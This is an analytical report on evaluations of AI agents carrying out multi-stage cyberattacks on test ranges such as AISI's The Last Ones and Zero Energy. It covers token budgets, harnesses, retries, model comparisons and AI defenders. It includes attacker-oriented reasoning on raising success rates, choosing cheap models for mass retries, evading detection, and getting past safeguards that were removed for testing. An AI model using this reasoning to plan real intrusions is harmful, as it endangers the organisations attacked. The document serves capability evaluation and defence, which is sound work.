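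The newer system captured all three practice machines in every run that counted, with or without the record. It never repeated a discovery task with the same objective. On one machine it averaged 6.3 decisions with the record and 9.0 without, but with no repetition for the record to prevent and only three runs each, the difference could easily be chance.

Keeping the record made the newer system's planning model write about 18 per cent more per decision on the easiest machine. The older system needed an extra call to the model to update the record, and its reasoning time per cycle rose from 99 to 287 seconds with no improvement in results.

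The newer system already stored its findings in a database and gave the planner a selection of them. The experiment therefore tested only an extra record on top of existing memory, and it doesn't show that agents can do without memory. The older system did not always retain earlier work, and in one failed run it analysed the same recorded network traffic again as if for the first time. But the researchers tried the extra record in that system only on the easiest machine, which it always captured with or without the record.

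The older system struggled mostly to apply what it knew. Lovelace and colleagues reviewed three failed runs and found that the agent had fixated on a failing approach in each. In one run, the password was the name of a file. The agent found the file but mistook its contents for the password, and spent about ten cycles guessing passwords.

Three exploratory runs on a longer target with Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, give the clearest sign that such problems persist. The agent used all 60 of its allowed decisions every time without gaining access. Each run contained 56 to 59 tasks, nearly all of them exploration or testing. The agent attempted no attacks in two of the runs, and its four attempts in the third all failed. It never repeated a task exactly, but it kept dividing its investigation of the same two services into smaller questions. This is the "too much exploration" that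 Deng and colleagues described, in a much newer model and without any apparent forgetting.

The harness could be partly responsible, though. It separated planning from execution, let the planner add only one task at a time, and limited the length of each planning turn. Its developers had seen the same pattern in their own run on that target. One of the three runs also lost an attack task when the target crashed and the researchers restored an earlier state. Testing Opus 5 in a different harness would help show whether the model or the harness was responsible.

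### Better models or better planning

Deng and colleagues list planning across ten or more steps among the problems that remain however capable the model is. Results on Singer and colleagues' networks had already suggested otherwise. Anthropic reports that in the first version of that research, no model completed an attack on any of ten networks without the Incalmo toolkit. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later statement from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with standard tools. In Anthropic's example from the first stage of an attack, an older model examined its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without looking for the targets. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 3.5 found them in seconds. Sonnet 4.5 completed this stage without the toolkit.

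Newer models have gone much further. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take human professionals days. According to the security news site CyberScoop, a newer version of the model completed AISI's range The Last Ones in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. GPT-6 Astra later reached the goal in all 11 of its completed runs on AISI's hardened network. Agents can now complete long attacks, so the strong version of Deng and colleagues' claim no longer holds.

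A planner may still help a model that can complete a long attack without one, because the model can waste much of its effort or fail in some runs by choosing the wrong path. The AISI success rates don't show why the other runs failed or whether a planner would have shortened the successful ones. CHECKMATE's savings came from targets that Claude Code could also solve, which is a reason to expect some benefit in such cases.

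The studies also suggest that some kinds of aid will stay useful longer than others as models improve. Extra memory doesn't help an agent that isn't forgetting anything. A rule for when to stop exploring and commit to an attack may stay useful for longer, judging by the runs with Opus 5. But that evidence comes from only three runs in one harness and is much weaker than the evidence that newer models can complete long attacks.

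To settle the question, researchers would need to run the same recent model on a long network many times with a planner and many times without one, and classify the failures as Deng and colleagues did. If planning failures were rare in both sets of runs, that model wouldn't need the planner on that network, though weaker models still might. Haiku 3.5's results with Incalmo suggest that an attacker without access to the best model could make up part of the difference with a better harness.

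## What a larger compute budget buys

An operator who can't get a better model or harness can still let the agent run longer. AISI has measured how much this helps on two cyber ranges that each take a long series of actions to complete.

### The two ranges and the March study

The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network but no password. It has to steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally copy data out of a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 milestones, which it calls steps. The second range, Cooling Tower, has seven milestones and models an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run machinery in a plant. Nobody defends either range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the agent also faces no penalty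 for actions that would set off an alarm on a real network.

Folkerts, Payne and colleagues at AISI and Irregular published the first results in March 2026 in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. They compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per run. If each call carries 100,000 tokens of history, 100 million tokens are enough for about 1,000 calls. The harness replaced older parts of the history with summaries.

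On The Last Ones, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 milestones with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of milestones completed by up to 59 per cent, and the best single run completed 22. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 milestones, and no run completed more than three.

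The 59 per cent is almost certainly a relative increase, since that would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 milestones to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for the model. Folkerts and colleagues found that the number of milestones rose roughly with the logarithm of the token count, and they saw no plateau. They add that the operator needs no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

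The evidence for "no plateau" is weaker than it sounds. According to AISI's April list of runs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never had a budget of more than 10 million tokens. Four of the other five models from that period were run only five times each with larger budgets.

McFadyen and colleagues later examined five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stalled at a low level, and the newest, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off near the top. They count a model as levelled off only if its average rises by less than a tenth of a milestone between 50 million and 100 million tokens. In a set of ten runs, this means that no run completed another milestone in that interval, so the extra tokens did not help the unfinished runs.

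### The price of the next milestone

When progress is logarithmic, multiplying the budget by a given factor always adds the same number of milestones. With B as the budget in millions of tokens and g as the gain from a tenfold increase, the average number of milestones is

M(B) = M(10) + g × log₁₀(B/10)

For Opus 4.6, M(10) is 9.8 and g is about 5.8, so each further milestone requires multiplying the total token budget by 10^(1/5.8), or about 1.49. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. The table uses that price and a logarithmic curve through the model's results at 10 million and 100 million tokens.

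| Average milestones | Tokens needed | Extra tokens for the last milestone | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 10 million | | |
| 10.8 | 14.9 million | 4.9 million | $4 |
| 11.8 | 22.1 million | 7.2 million | $6 |
| 12.8 | 32.9 million | 10.8 million | $9 |
| 13.8 | 48.9 million | 16.0 million | $14 |
| 14.8 | 72.8 million | 23.9 million | $20 |

The fifth extra milestone costs almost five times as much as the first. If the curve continued, Opus 4.6 would need about 67 billion tokens per run, or $57,000, to complete all 32 milestones every time. Nobody has tested a budget of that size on the range, and the curve could steepen or flatten well before that point. Switching to a better model improved results more efficiently. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 milestones with 100 million tokens. That was about six more than Opus 4.6, roughly the gain Opus 4.6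 got from a tenfold increase in budget.

The price rises partly because the later milestones involve more work. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack and about six hours for the part that the best run completed. That is 16 minutes each for the first 22 milestones and 48 minutes each for the last ten. (AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.)

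The cost of a given token budget also varies widely between models. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, at their developers' advertised prices. An operator could make 71 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.6. However, DeepSeek made less progress on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5 did, and the extra runs are of little use if they all stall at the same place.

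### From partial progress to complete attacks

None of the models in the March study finished either range. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs. It did not complete Cooling Tower. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

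*GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, The Decoder's account of AISI's first evaluation of the model, reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on The Last Ones in two of ten runs. AISI's May post reports three of ten and doesn't explain the change. With so few runs, a difference of one success hardly matters. GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower in the first evaluation, and the May post gives no result for it on that range.

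The early failures on Cooling Tower are poor evidence of how well agents can attack industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both got stuck on the ordinary computer systems between them and the control system, so an agent with expert knowledge of industrial machinery could have received the same score.

### Success across a chain of milestones

Suppose that all 32 milestones are equally hard, that success at one doesn't affect the next, and that a single failure ends the run. If p is the chance of completing each milestone, the chance of completing the whole attack is

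p^32

An overall success rate of 30 per cent then requires p = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3 per cent at each milestone. A rate of 60 per cent requires about 98.4 per cent. Cutting the failure rate at each milestone from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent therefore doubles the number of complete attacks. An agent with a 90 per cent chance at each milestone would finish only 3 per cent of its runs.

On a real network or a cyber range, a failure rarely ends the attack, because the agent can try again. If each attempt at a milestone independently succeeds 56 per cent of the time, an agent allowed four attempts has a 96.3 per cent chance of passing it. A fifth attempt at every milestone would raise that chance to 98.4 per cent and the overall success rate from 30 to 59 per cent. A larger budget can thus produce many more complete attacks by allowing more retries. Real attempts are less independent, since an agent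 that has misunderstood a service may make the same mistake five times. An agent may also find another route that avoids the milestone.

The milestones also differ in difficulty. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh milestone and then stalled. If an agent were certain to complete 29 milestones and had a 67 per cent chance of completing each of the other three, its overall success rate would still be 30 per cent.

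Mythos Preview's April results are somewhat more consistent with a few hard milestones than with 32 equally hard ones. Its ten runs completed about 220 milestones in total. The three successful runs account for 96 of these, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 each. If all 32 milestones were equally hard and runs could not retry, failed runs would complete about 12 on average. Seven failed runs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the main obstacles came fairly late.

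The simple calculation still shows why tests of single skills can mislead. An agent that solves nine out of ten isolated puzzles can look highly capable but almost never finish a long attack if it gets one try at each stage. The calculation also shows that a large rise in complete attacks doesn't require a large rise in skill. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview may have been only slightly better at most milestones, or much better at two or three. The difference between three and six successes could also be partly luck, because their confidence intervals overlap.

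### How a low cap understates an agent

On The Last Ones, the token budget can determine whether an agent appears able to complete the attack at all. AISI found that no model it tested finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million tokens, both versions of Mythos Preview would have scored zero out of ten.

The same problem affects shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private collection of hacking tasks with unusually large limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns of the loop at Irregular. Earlier models had often stopped improving well before such limits, but models released since November 2025 could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate.

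About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A single attempt with the larger limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. That cost becomes a problem for evaluators, who have to repeat many tasks several times, but not for an attacker with one target.

AISI later compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long requires about five to ten times as many tokens. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions. Tasks vary widely around this trend, but the trend explains why a token cap that is generous for a puzzle can make a long attack impossible.

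The token cap also changes estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. AISI measures task length by how long an expert would need, and estimates the length at which an agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, the estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is shaky because the longest task in the collection took 12 hours when AISI described it in May. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is an extrapolation.

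AISI kept the 2.5-million-token cap so that it could compare new models with old ones, but it found that the cap understates recent growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. Among models from the past year, that length grew about 60 per cent faster when AISI estimated it at 50 million tokens, because newer models gained more from the extra budget. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

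Even a cap of 50 million tokens can be too low. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, a later AISI range, but Help Net Security reports that its median run used 73.1 million tokens. A 50-million-token cap would have stopped at least half of those runs.

### Why longer runs can still fail more often

In MAPTA's results, attempts that used more tokens were less likely to succeed. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's findings, because MAPTA's correlations compare attempts at puzzles of differing difficulty, while AISI's curves show results on the same tasks as the budget grows.

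A higher token cap can produce more successes even if long runs fail more often than short ones. Suppose an agent solves each of ten easy tasks with 2 million tokens. Of ten hard tasks, it solves six with 30 million tokens each and never solves the other four. It solves 10 of the 20 tasks with a cap of 10 million tokens per task, and 16 with a cap of 50 million. With the higher cap, successful runs use an average of 12.5 million tokens and failed runs use all 50 million.

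A higher cap could hardly have hurt the results in this comparison, because AISI's curves are cumulative and can only stay level or rise. An operator needs to know whether the additional successes are worth the extra tokens. On the ten hard tasks in the example, a cap of 30 million tokens gives six successes for 300 million tokens, or 50 million each. Raising the cap to 50 million gives the same six successes for 63 million each, because the four runs that never succeed continue for longer. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks, where the number of tokens used per success fell as the budget grew and then rose again.

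An operator can also use the same number of tokens on one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on tasks outside security. For programming and advanced mathematics, splitting the budget among ten runs began to help only near the largest budgets they tested, because each run needed enough tokens to make progress. On The Last Ones, a more extreme case, ten runs of 10 million tokens would have produced no complete attacks with any model AISI had tested.

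Once a run has stalled, starting a new one is probably a better use of the money than continuing. As late as May, AISI expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview made no measurable progress after 50 million. If its success rate was already 60 per cent by then and the runs were independent, two runs of 100 million tokens would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one complete attack. Four runs of 50 million would use the same number of tokens and have a 97 per cent chance.

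## How models differ on the same network

The designers of The Last Ones planted a route through it for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reports how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy, a harder range with no planted route. Zero Energy simulates a company network, and specialists had reviewed its security design. Two of the models broke in on every completed run, and the third never did.

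### Zero Energy

The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three parts (corporate, management and research), each with its own system of Windows accounts. AISI built the network with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software on the machines reacts automatically to attacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the work took five months. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet, adds that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

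The agents started without a password on a machine connected to the network. They had to gain control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network and prove it by retrieving the stored form of an administrator's password. AISI told them only the goal, and Mathur reports that they had no internet access.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
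| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The samples are too small to distinguish the two Astra models on reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly less reliable, and very few runs would be enough to show it. If Sol had made only three of the 15 runs and were as reliable as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's is 1 in 455.

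Sol's failure is surprising because it had the best result of any model on The Last Ones in AISI's July 2026 comparison and nearly completed the range, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Sol can therefore sustain a long attack when somebody has planted the weaknesses. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The most likely explanation for the gap is that finding a route nobody planted takes a kind of research The Last Ones never required.

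That explanation isn't certain. AISI says a larger budget or a better harness could improve the results. This presumably applies to Sol too, so its score of zero under AISI's conditions doesn't prove that it can't do the task.

### What the medians show

GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's and cost 2.6 times as much. Switching to the newer model would have saved an operator roughly 60% on this network, but part of that saving came from OpenAI's price cuts rather than from less computing work.

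According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra. Cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens, 60 per cent less. GPT-6 Astra's prices must therefore have been $10 for input, $50 for output and $1 for cached input.

These prices make it possible to estimate what the newer model's median run would have cost before the cut. Help Net Security gives the run's size as 73.1 million tokens. Let c be the number of cached tokens, in millions. They cost $0.40c, which leaves 168 − 0.4c dollars for everything else. At the old prices the cached tokens would have cost $1 per million and everything else 1/0.8 times as much, so the whole run would have cost

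c + (168 − 0.4c)/0.8 = 210 + 0.5c

Given the total of 73.1 million tokens, c must be between about 55, if all the other tokens were new input at $8, and about 70, if they were all output at $40. The run would therefore have cost between $237 and $245 at the old prices.

The price cut accounts for the difference between $168 and $240 (a factor of 1.4), and lower token use accounts for the difference between $240 and $429 (a factor of 1.8). The newer model was more efficient, but by less than the difference in raw costs. This estimate assumes that AISI's token count includes cached input, that AISI applied these prices (Diario TI says AISI used OpenAI's public ones), and that the median token count and median cost describe similar runs.

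The time saving is harder to explain. GPT-6.2 Astra finished 2.8 times as fast as the older model, but its usage, measured in dollars at constant prices, was only 1.8 times lower, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 unexplained. It may generate text faster or have chosen quicker tools, or OpenAI's servers could have been less busy during its runs. The medians don't show how much each of these contributed, and an operator elsewhere could see a different time saving from the same two models.

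The runs also varied widely around the median. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. The Jakarta Post gives "just over five hours" as the time the model took, although half of the 12 runs took about three times as long or longer. The fastest run is useful for estimating how little time a defender might have, but budgeting for an attack requires the mean cost, which may be well above $168.

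GPT-6 Astra's median may be slightly too low as well. It excludes the run that ended because of an infrastructure fault, and longer runs are more likely to hit such faults.

### How far the result reaches

The most serious problem was a mistake in the range's router configuration, which let the agents reach protected internal systems directly from their starting machine. AISI had meant them to break into the network's outward-facing machines first. The agents still had no login details, but they skipped a stage of the attack, so the recorded times and costs don't cover a complete break-in from outside. AISI plans to fix the fault and test agents from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

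AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. That protection might have blocked some ways of obtaining an administrator's password data, which the test required agents to do. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The protective software ran, but no person or AI system was monitoring the network or responding to the agents.

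AISI also used versions of the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with attacks. This doesn't make the network any easier, but a customer using the public version would have to get past the safeguards to repeat the result.

Other differences from a real company could make Zero Energy easier or harder to attack. It is small and has no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. It also has no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that give attackers easy openings. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

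These limits cast more doubt on whether the Astra models can break into well-protected companies than on how the models compare. As far as AISI's account shows, Sol had the same unintended advantage and still failed. However, the test left out the stage of getting past the outward-facing machines, so the ranking could change if some models are better at that than others.

The comparison also covers only OpenAI's models. AISI did not run Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Zero Energy. It tested that model in April on another network, The Last Ones, and results from different networks can't be used to rank two models with any precision. The results therefore don't directly support Infosecurity Magazine's claim that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. AISI says it will test other companies' models on Zero Energy.

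### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests

Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a much wider range of targets. Some were short challenges that each test one type of skill:

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 100% | 94% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 100% | 85% |
| Evading detection | 52% | 51% |

The difference was larger on Irregular's longer scenarios, one of which no OpenAI model had previously solved. This is expected because small differences at each stage compound over a long attack. The short challenges also understate Astra's lead because it already gets the maximum score on two of the three skills.

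GPT-6 Astra and Sol are practically equal at evasion, so Astra's advantage on Zero Energy probably comes mainly from finding a way through. Automatic protection on that network could block an agent's actions, but nobody was watching for an intruder. The gap between the models could be smaller on a network where the attacker must also stay hidden from human defenders.

OpenAI's *path to astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more token-efficient than Sol in cybersecurity. This is the company's claim about its own model, and the Zero Energy results can't be used to check it because Sol had no successful runs there to compare.

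Irregular and AISI probably use "hardened" differently, which would explain why their findings on GPT-6 Astra seem to conflict. Irregular reports that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Three months later, AISI called Zero Energy a hardened network, and the same model solved it in every run it completed. However, Zero Energy was not fully hardened during the test, because some protections were switched off and a router fault exposed its internal systems.

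OpenAI's safety framework classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Astra models did something close to this on Zero Energy. According to Diario TI, OpenAI already classes both models as Critical.

### The model and the harness

Model tests don't measure how much a better harness could add to a model's performance. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested 18 US and Chinese models and concluded that risk shouldn't be measured one model at a time. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, the company argues that weaker models can still do real harm when an attacker combines them with good tools, memory and an attack harness. Booz Allen released a product for misleading AI attackers alongside its report, so it has a commercial interest in defining the threat broadly.

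Independent research supports the argument, at least for older models. Deng and colleagues' web puzzles allow a rough comparison of the two effects:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Model, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Original PentestGPT harness | 27% to 42% |
| Harness, from worst to best of five | GPT-5 | 40% to 49% |
| Harness, from a basic loop to PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2 | 54% to 85% |

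The newer model added 15 percentage points. Choosing the best of the five existing harnesses added nine, but a new harness with better tools, planning and memory added 31. On the larger networks that Singer and colleagues built, changing the harness raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from three networks out of 40 to 37. The size of each effect depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose, and comparing a poor harness with an excellent one will always make harnesses look important, so these results don't show that the harness generally matters more than the model.

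The effects of the model and the harness also aren't additive. In *Out of the Cage*, the harness that raised the temperature after repeated moves helped GPT-3.5 but hurt GPT-4, so GPT-4's lead over 30 runs shrank from about 30 wins to five. No single percentage can therefore describe how much of the performance is due to the model. Researchers can separate the effects only by running every model with every harness and reporting the result for each pair.

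Nobody has published such a comparison on Zero Energy. If AISI used the same harness for all three models, changing the model was enough to go from no successes with Sol to success in every completed run with the Astra models. A different harness could not have raised the Astra models' success rate, though it might have made them faster. It could still help Sol a great deal.

### How far open-weight models trail

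Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The capability gap between these models and the best closed ones therefore affects how soon an ability reaches people whom a provider would refuse or block.

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matched. It compared them on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on The Last Ones.

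| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About level with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. Its gap is four months on the short tasks, measured from the release of Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and seven months on the range, measured from Opus 4.5 (November 2025). For most of 2025, AISI put the general gap at six to ten months.

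The measure is coarse. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are consecutive releases, so it cannot give a result between four months and seven. A model with ability halfway between theirs would get one number or the other depending on small variations in its score. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios. AISI also did not tune the tests for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

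Both models nevertheless compared less well with closed models on the range than on the short tasks. AISI can't tell whether they lacked particular attack skills or lost track of a long plan. Either way, an operator may find that a model that matches another on short tasks falls behind it on a network.

Haigh used a lag of four to six months to predict that open-weight models will probably match the Astra models' abilities during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so AISI's range of four to seven months would put the date between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This is a guess about models that don't exist yet. AISI warned in July that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models have since made another jump. If the gap grows with the length and difficulty of the attack, as AISI's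 two tests hint, open-weight models could take longer to catch up on a network like Zero Energy.

Kimi K3, another open-weight model, also trails the leading closed US models, according to a preliminary joint evaluation that AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in July. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi K3 was inconsistent but solved more tasks at least once than any other model. If it behaves the same way in attacks, its lower average may matter less to an attacker who can easily retry than to a company that needs consistent results.

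Closed models lose part of their advantage when they refuse. On the *AgentCyberRange* tasks described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 led DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 by only three or four percentage points, and its score excluded its refusals. An operator would have to count those as failures, which would narrow the lead further.

### Speed, cost and rank

On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than the only other model that succeeded, and at least as reliable. Such a clear result is unusual, and both models are versions of one company's product. When models come from different developers, the cheaper one is often not the more successful one.

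Assuming a mean cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that costs $10 per run would be cheaper per success if it succeeded more than 6 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, at AISI's estimate of $1.19 for 100 million tokens, would need only one success in 141 runs. There is no sign that it would achieve this on Zero Energy, since it did poorly on the easier range. But ruling out that success rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 420 consecutive failures, which is more runs than a normal test includes, though they would cost only about $500 in total.

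An attacker who tried this on a real network would need hundreds of attempts, many of them after the defenders had noticed. The more expensive model is the better choice for a single target if time or secrecy matters, while the cheap model makes more sense for someone who has thousands of targets and doesn't care which one is breached.

A smaller model from the same generation might be better value than either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost, but AISI did not include it in the Zero Energy tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a reason for caution, because it came close to Astra on Irregular's short challenges but failed completely on the hard network.

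Model rankings hold across some targets but not others. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every skill in Irregular's tests and on Zero Energy, and GLM-5.2 stayed ahead of DeepSeek V4-Pro on both of AISI's tests. Some rankings reversed in older results. Llama 3.3 70B was the most efficient of four models on DefenderBench's simple chain of machines but fell far behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the less regular network. On Erdem's easy server, a stricter definition of a break-in would have swapped the first- and last-place models.

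The reversals in ranking mostly involve models with different strengths, tested on targets that require different skills. A newer model is more likely to keep its lead over an older one from the same developer, but the size of that lead can vary widely between tests. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by one percentage point on evasion, by six points on simulated network attacks and by the maximum possible margin on Zero Energy.

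## Defended networks and real targets

No security team was watching Zero Energy, so an agent whose attack failed could try again and lose only time and tokens. On a defended network, each attempt can also raise an alarm and lead the defenders to shut the attacker out.

### The cost of being noticed

Suppose that each attempt at one stage of an attack succeeds with probability p and leads the defenders to expel the attacker with probability d. Otherwise the attacker can try again with the same chances. The probability s of eventual success is then

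s = p + (1 − p − d)s

because the attacker either succeeds at once or, if it is still in the network, faces the same situation again. Solving for s gives

s = p/(p + d)

The table uses p = 0.3. The last column is for an attack with five such stages, which ends if the attacker is expelled at any stage.

| Chance of expulsion per attempt (d) | Eventual success at one stage | Average number of attempts | Success at all five stages |
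|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.3 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 91% | 3.0 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 2.5 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 1.7 | 3% |

A 3 per cent risk per attempt looks small, but it stops more than a third of the five-stage attacks.

Without defenders, redundant actions only delay success. With defenders, they also make it less likely, because each one adds a risk of expulsion and no chance of progress. If a share r of the attempts is redundant, and these are as noticeable as the rest, the probability of success at one stage falls to

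p(1 − r)/(p(1 − r) + d)

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.1, an agent that wastes no attempts completes all five stages 24 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for an agent that wastes half its attempts.

The model is crude. An alarm makes defenders look harder, so d should rise as the attack goes on. Actions also differ in how noticeable they are. Thousands of failed logins, for example, stand out far more than reading a file on a machine the attacker already controls. An expelled attacker may also come back by another route.

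Speed can also matter more than stealth. If defenders need three hours after the first alarm to shut out an intruder, an agent that finishes in two hours succeeds however many alarms it sets off, while one that needs 15 hours has to stay unnoticed for the first 12. Mathur reports that AISI makes a similar distinction, saying a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any security team that is watching.

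### Tests against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compares the same attacks with and without AI defenders active on the network. The researchers tried three arrangements: one defender on a machine the attacker was likely to pass through, one on every machine, and one with administrator access to the whole network. On two practice networks, of six and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag without defenders present and none against the most effective arrangement. However, each run lasted only 60 minutes, so the defenders might have lost a longer contest.

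The researchers then used two larger ranges from a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. On a military network, the attacker compromised all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a company network, the defender only slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45 per cent. That defender ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster on the company network but failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

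*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) used the same two ranges to study whether agents can imitate known hacking groups. In every run, the attacking agent used Opus 4.6 and received the documented habits of one of five groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. The defender started 30 minutes early to secure the network, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. Each of the 20 combinations of group, range and defender had one run.

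| Range | Defender's model | Machines compromised in each of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Company network | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 |
| Company network | alias2-mini | 6, 10, 10, 11, 12 |
| Military network | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Military network | alias2-mini | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 |

Balassone and colleagues count every run on the company network as a win for the attacker and every run on the military network as a successful defence or a stalemate. The split is slightly less clear-cut than that, because one run on each network ended with two compromised machines. In the company run, classed as a win for the attacker, the defender had confined the attacker to the two firewalls. In the military run, classed as a defence, the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended.

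The study had no runs without a defender, so it can't show how much the defenders contributed. Balassone and colleagues say that in the earlier work an unopposed attacker needed about four hours to take the company network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take the military one. At an even pace, five and a half hours would have been enough to take only about two of the 16 military machines. A result of zero is therefore close to what the attacker might have managed without a defender. The researchers attribute the result mainly to the way the military network is divided into isolated sections.

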